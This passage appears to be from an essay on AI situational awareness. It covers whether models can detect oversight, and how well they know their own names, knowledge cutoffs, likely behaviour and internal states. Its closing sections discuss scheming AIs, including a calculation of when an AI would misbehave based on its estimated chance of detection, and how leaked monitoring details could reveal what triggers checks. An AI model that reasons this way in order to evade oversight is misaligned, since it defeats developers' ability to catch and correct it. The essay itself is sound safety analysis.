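The text of a conversation is the same whether someone reads it a week later or nobody does. The text therefore has a likelihood ratio of one between the two cases, and even a more intelligent AI could not use it to tell which is true. If the company picks conversations to read at random, even an AI that knew the exact rate could not tell whether this conversation was one of them.

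The AI can still learn such details from disclosures and leaks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents' briefing listed some of the rules that a monitoring program enforced. A published description of a company's monitoring may end up in the training data of its next model, though the company may have changed the system by then. If checks have visible results, such as a blocked answer, an AI that keeps notes could gradually learn what triggers them.

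### A good suspicion and some false memories

A transcript published by OpenAI shows a model reasoning at length about whether it is being overseen. The model, which calls itself ChatGPT, had to read a multiple-choice question about a virus on an Australian horse farm and say whether the text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The exercise comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset. In an interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans describes the dataset as a set of about 12,000 questions in roughly 17 tasks.

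The model concluded several times that it was probably in a test. It had good clues: the text looked like an exam question, and the user had marked where a passage started and ended, which users rarely do. The model also tried to work out who had written the test and which answer they would count as correct, but it had almost no evidence for either.

The AI mostly credited the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but also considered Anthropic and a public collection of tests run by OpenAI. It briefly considered a "situational awareness" dataset, but credited that to Redwood too. It "recalled" similar test items about whales, Nepal and the Berlin Wall, sometimes with the supposed correct answer, though it repeatedly said it was unsure. It answered "no", largely because it seemed to remember that answer from the answer key.

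The text was part of a test, so "yes" was the more natural answer, and the model had good reasons to give it. Its mistake was to go further and invent the facts it was missing. One transcript can't show how often this happens. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified BrowseComp from a similar starting point, so a model can sometimes name a test if it remembers the published version well enough.

### Which company made me?

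A model's name is as arbitrary as its random seed, but developers usually tell the model its name. When they don't, or when the model fails to learn it, the model often gives the name of a better-known model from another developer.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. They also collected user reports, such as one of Google's Gemini-Pro identifying itself in Chinese as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Some users suspected that companies had relabelled other companies' models. The researchers compared the outputs of models that misidentified themselves with those of other models, found clear differences, and attributed the errors to hallucination. Those differences are good evidence against relabelling, but a model could still have learned another model's name by training on some of that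 model's answers.

Newer models make the same mistake. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some gave more than one wrong answer. One of Baidu's models said it came from "OpenCore AI". *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to make models misstate their identity, and found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These studies tested different models with different prompts, so they can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

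The prompt makes a difference. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each, nine named the right model family every time. The tenth, GLM, said it was Claude in half its answers.

A model that had never learned its name might reasonably guess a famous one, since the best-known companies run many of the assistants people use. But every model from a small company that guessed this way would be wrong. A model could sometimes do better by studying its own writing. But in Desai and colleagues' experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 mistook most of Kimi K3's texts for Claude's, so Kimi might examine its own writing carefully and still conclude that it was Claude.

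### When does my knowledge end?

A cut-off date should be easier to infer, because a model knows about many events before the date and few or none after it. Even so, talkie often placed itself decades too early, and much more capable models also get the date wrong.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers became sharply worse. They compared these dates with the training cutoff each model gave when asked and the one its developer had stated. Some models' answers got worse in two steps, and for these the table shows the later date.

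| Model | Date the model gave | Developer's date | Measured date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2021 | August 2023 | August 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

GPT-OSS-120B probably did not work out its answer, a cut-off date of September 2021, from what it knew. That is the cut-off date of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes gave it too. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini may both have been repeating a date that earlier chatbots often gave.

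Other models may underestimate their cut-off date for a better reason. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model has read relatively little about the last few months before its cut-off. A careful reasoner could allow for this. Some models overestimate the date instead. Llama 3.3 70B gave the date stated by its developer, December 2023, but its knowledge of the news declined after September.

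To infer its cut-off, a model has to know what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as share prices and inflation figures. Each model had to choose the right value from a short list and separately say whether it knew the value or was guessing. The main accuracy figures leave out facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so guessing would score about 27%.

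GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of these facts but chose the correct answer for 76%. It was right 95% of the time when it said it knew the answer, and still right 61% of the time when it said it did not. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51.

These claims were unreliable for single facts but informative across many. GPT-5 stopped claiming to know facts dated from the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter in which its accuracy dropped. So it could probably have estimated its cut-off by quizzing itself on many dated facts and noting where its claims to know them stopped. The same method would have misled Llama 3.3 70B, which kept claiming to know economic facts dated up to seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

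Llama's accuracy on these facts declined after mid-2021, more than two years before its knowledge of the news did. News stories appear in many articles in a model's training data, while a monthly exchange rate may appear only a few times. A model's knowledge may therefore have no single end date, even though its developer states one.

### How would I behave?

An AI planning ahead would also need to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared 12 models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine sets of tests. One set covered many school and university subjects, and measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

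The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean they were no guide to it.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model predicts itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts "capable AI agents in general" from the same description | 0.16 |
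| The model predicts itself after seeing its own record in similar cases | 0.19 |
| A different model predicts it from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model predicts itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model predicts AI agents in general from the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models did no better when the question was about themselves. The predictions they made from the exact test questions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). They also predicted that they would behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general would.

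Self-prediction is weak partly because models behave alike on some tests, so self-knowledge can add little to the predictions. But it was also weak on the tests of whether agents follow company policies, where most of the predictable variation was specific to each model. Three leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not do noticeably better than the smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

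Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's rate of giving in to users exists only as a consequence of its weights. The model can calculate a single answer without representing how it would act across hundreds of other conversations. They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

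### Can a model look inside itself?

People can know some things about themselves without inferring them from evidence that others could see. For example, you can usually tell that you are hungry without observing your own behavior. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing your own mental states that nobody else has. An AI with good privileged access could learn things about itself that no prompt revealed.

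Some apparent cases of introspection are ordinary inference. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model had correctly identified its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work showing that the model's answer depended on the style of the sentence rather than on the actual setting. A different model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as well.

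*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In its main positive example, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and it predicted them better than a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. In a negative example, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

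A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a question. Lindsey told the model that researchers might have inserted a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

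Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the strength and location that worked best, and other Claude models did worse. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may have invented other details in their replies.

Researchers later tested what the models were detecting. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that inserting a concept into the small model Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which fully explained its apparent success at detecting the insertion. But the model also identified the altered sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. It could do this only when the researchers made the change in the network's early layers.

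*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a case in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models still often reported an inserted thought, even when the researchers had explained the difference. The models' reports may therefore show only that they can tell when something is unusual. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models that had done best, because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

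Other results suggest that models can detect more than they usually report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of insertions. After the researchers removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, though its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. But before post-training, the model could not tell insertions from normal operation, so post-training also seems to create the ability.

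*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar effect from prompting. When researchers asked a model whether they had inserted a concept, it was barely more likely to say "yes" if they had. When they explained how a model might detect an insertion, it detected 39.9% of them, with few extra false alarms. Today's low success rates are therefore a poor guide to what later models could do.

Even with better introspection, a model would not come close to knowing its own weights. The experiments on Gemma used 500 concepts. If a model named the right one every time, each answer would give about nine bits of information about a temporary state, while its weights contain hundreds of billions of bits. Introspection would also not help with facts outside the model, such as whether anyone will read its answer. It might help a model predict its own behavior, since its tendencies are at least somewhere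 inside it.

### Does an AI need to know the details?

Carlsmith doubts that these gaps offer much protection against scheming. A model may not know which server it is on or exactly how its developers calculate its rewards, but he thinks that to start scheming it would need only a rough understanding that it is in training and that doing well there could bring it more power later.

The post *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* extends this argument to a model's own goals. It describes an AI that behaves well now and cannot predict that it will behave very badly in some future situation. Such an AI might still reason that it could turn out to have long-term goals. Power gained now would then be useful, and the AI would lose little by having done well in training if it turned out to have no such goals. The post compares this AI to someone who freezes their eggs because they are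 unsure whether they will want children.

The post gives a rough estimate of 4.5% for the chance that people would understand a misaligned AI's goals better than the AI did. This is the product of a 25% chance that the AI cannot learn its goals by introspection, a 30% chance that it cannot learn them by reflecting on its behaviour, and a 60% chance that people can study its goals in ways that it cannot. Multiplying the three assumes that they are independent, but an AI that is bad at introspection may well be bad at reflection too, which would make the true figure higher. A misaligned AI that did not know its own goals would not necessarily be safer, because it could honestly deny having bad intentions and a lie detector would not expose it.

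Those who think the gaps matter point out that an AI with a motive to misbehave may not be able to get away with it. Evans says in the interview that an AI would probably fail to get away with it if it did not understand what it was or its circumstances. It would have to recognise when oversight was strong and when it was weak. An AI that knows only that someone checks some of its work cannot reliably tell the difference.

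A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Suppose misbehaving would gain an AI 1 unit of whatever it wants if nobody noticed, and cost it 9 units if somebody did. If *p* is the chance that somebody notices, the AI expects to gain from misbehaving only if:

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 9

The AI misbehaves when its estimate of *p* is below 10%. If it thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, its average estimate is 20%, so it behaves well. If it learned that *p* was 1%, it would misbehave, so its ignorance protects the developer.

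But ignorance can also make an AI bolder. If it thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, its average estimate is 8%, so it misbehaves, although it would have held back if it had known that *p* was 15%. An AI that invents the missing details, as the model in the OpenAI transcript did, could be bolder still. The developer would be more likely to catch a reckless AI, but perhaps only after it had done damage.

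So Carlsmith is right about an AI that plans to behave well and wait, because waiting requires hardly any information. Such an AI may never find a moment that seems safe, and would then do useful work indefinitely, though its developers could learn nothing about its motives from its good behaviour. The reply is stronger for an AI that has to choose when to act, particularly if one failure would end its chances.

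A developer can protect some facts better than others. If details of a monitoring system leak, the developer can change which interactions it checks and how suspicious they have to be. But if an AI has inferred that the developer checks its work, the developer can make that conclusion false only if it stops checking.
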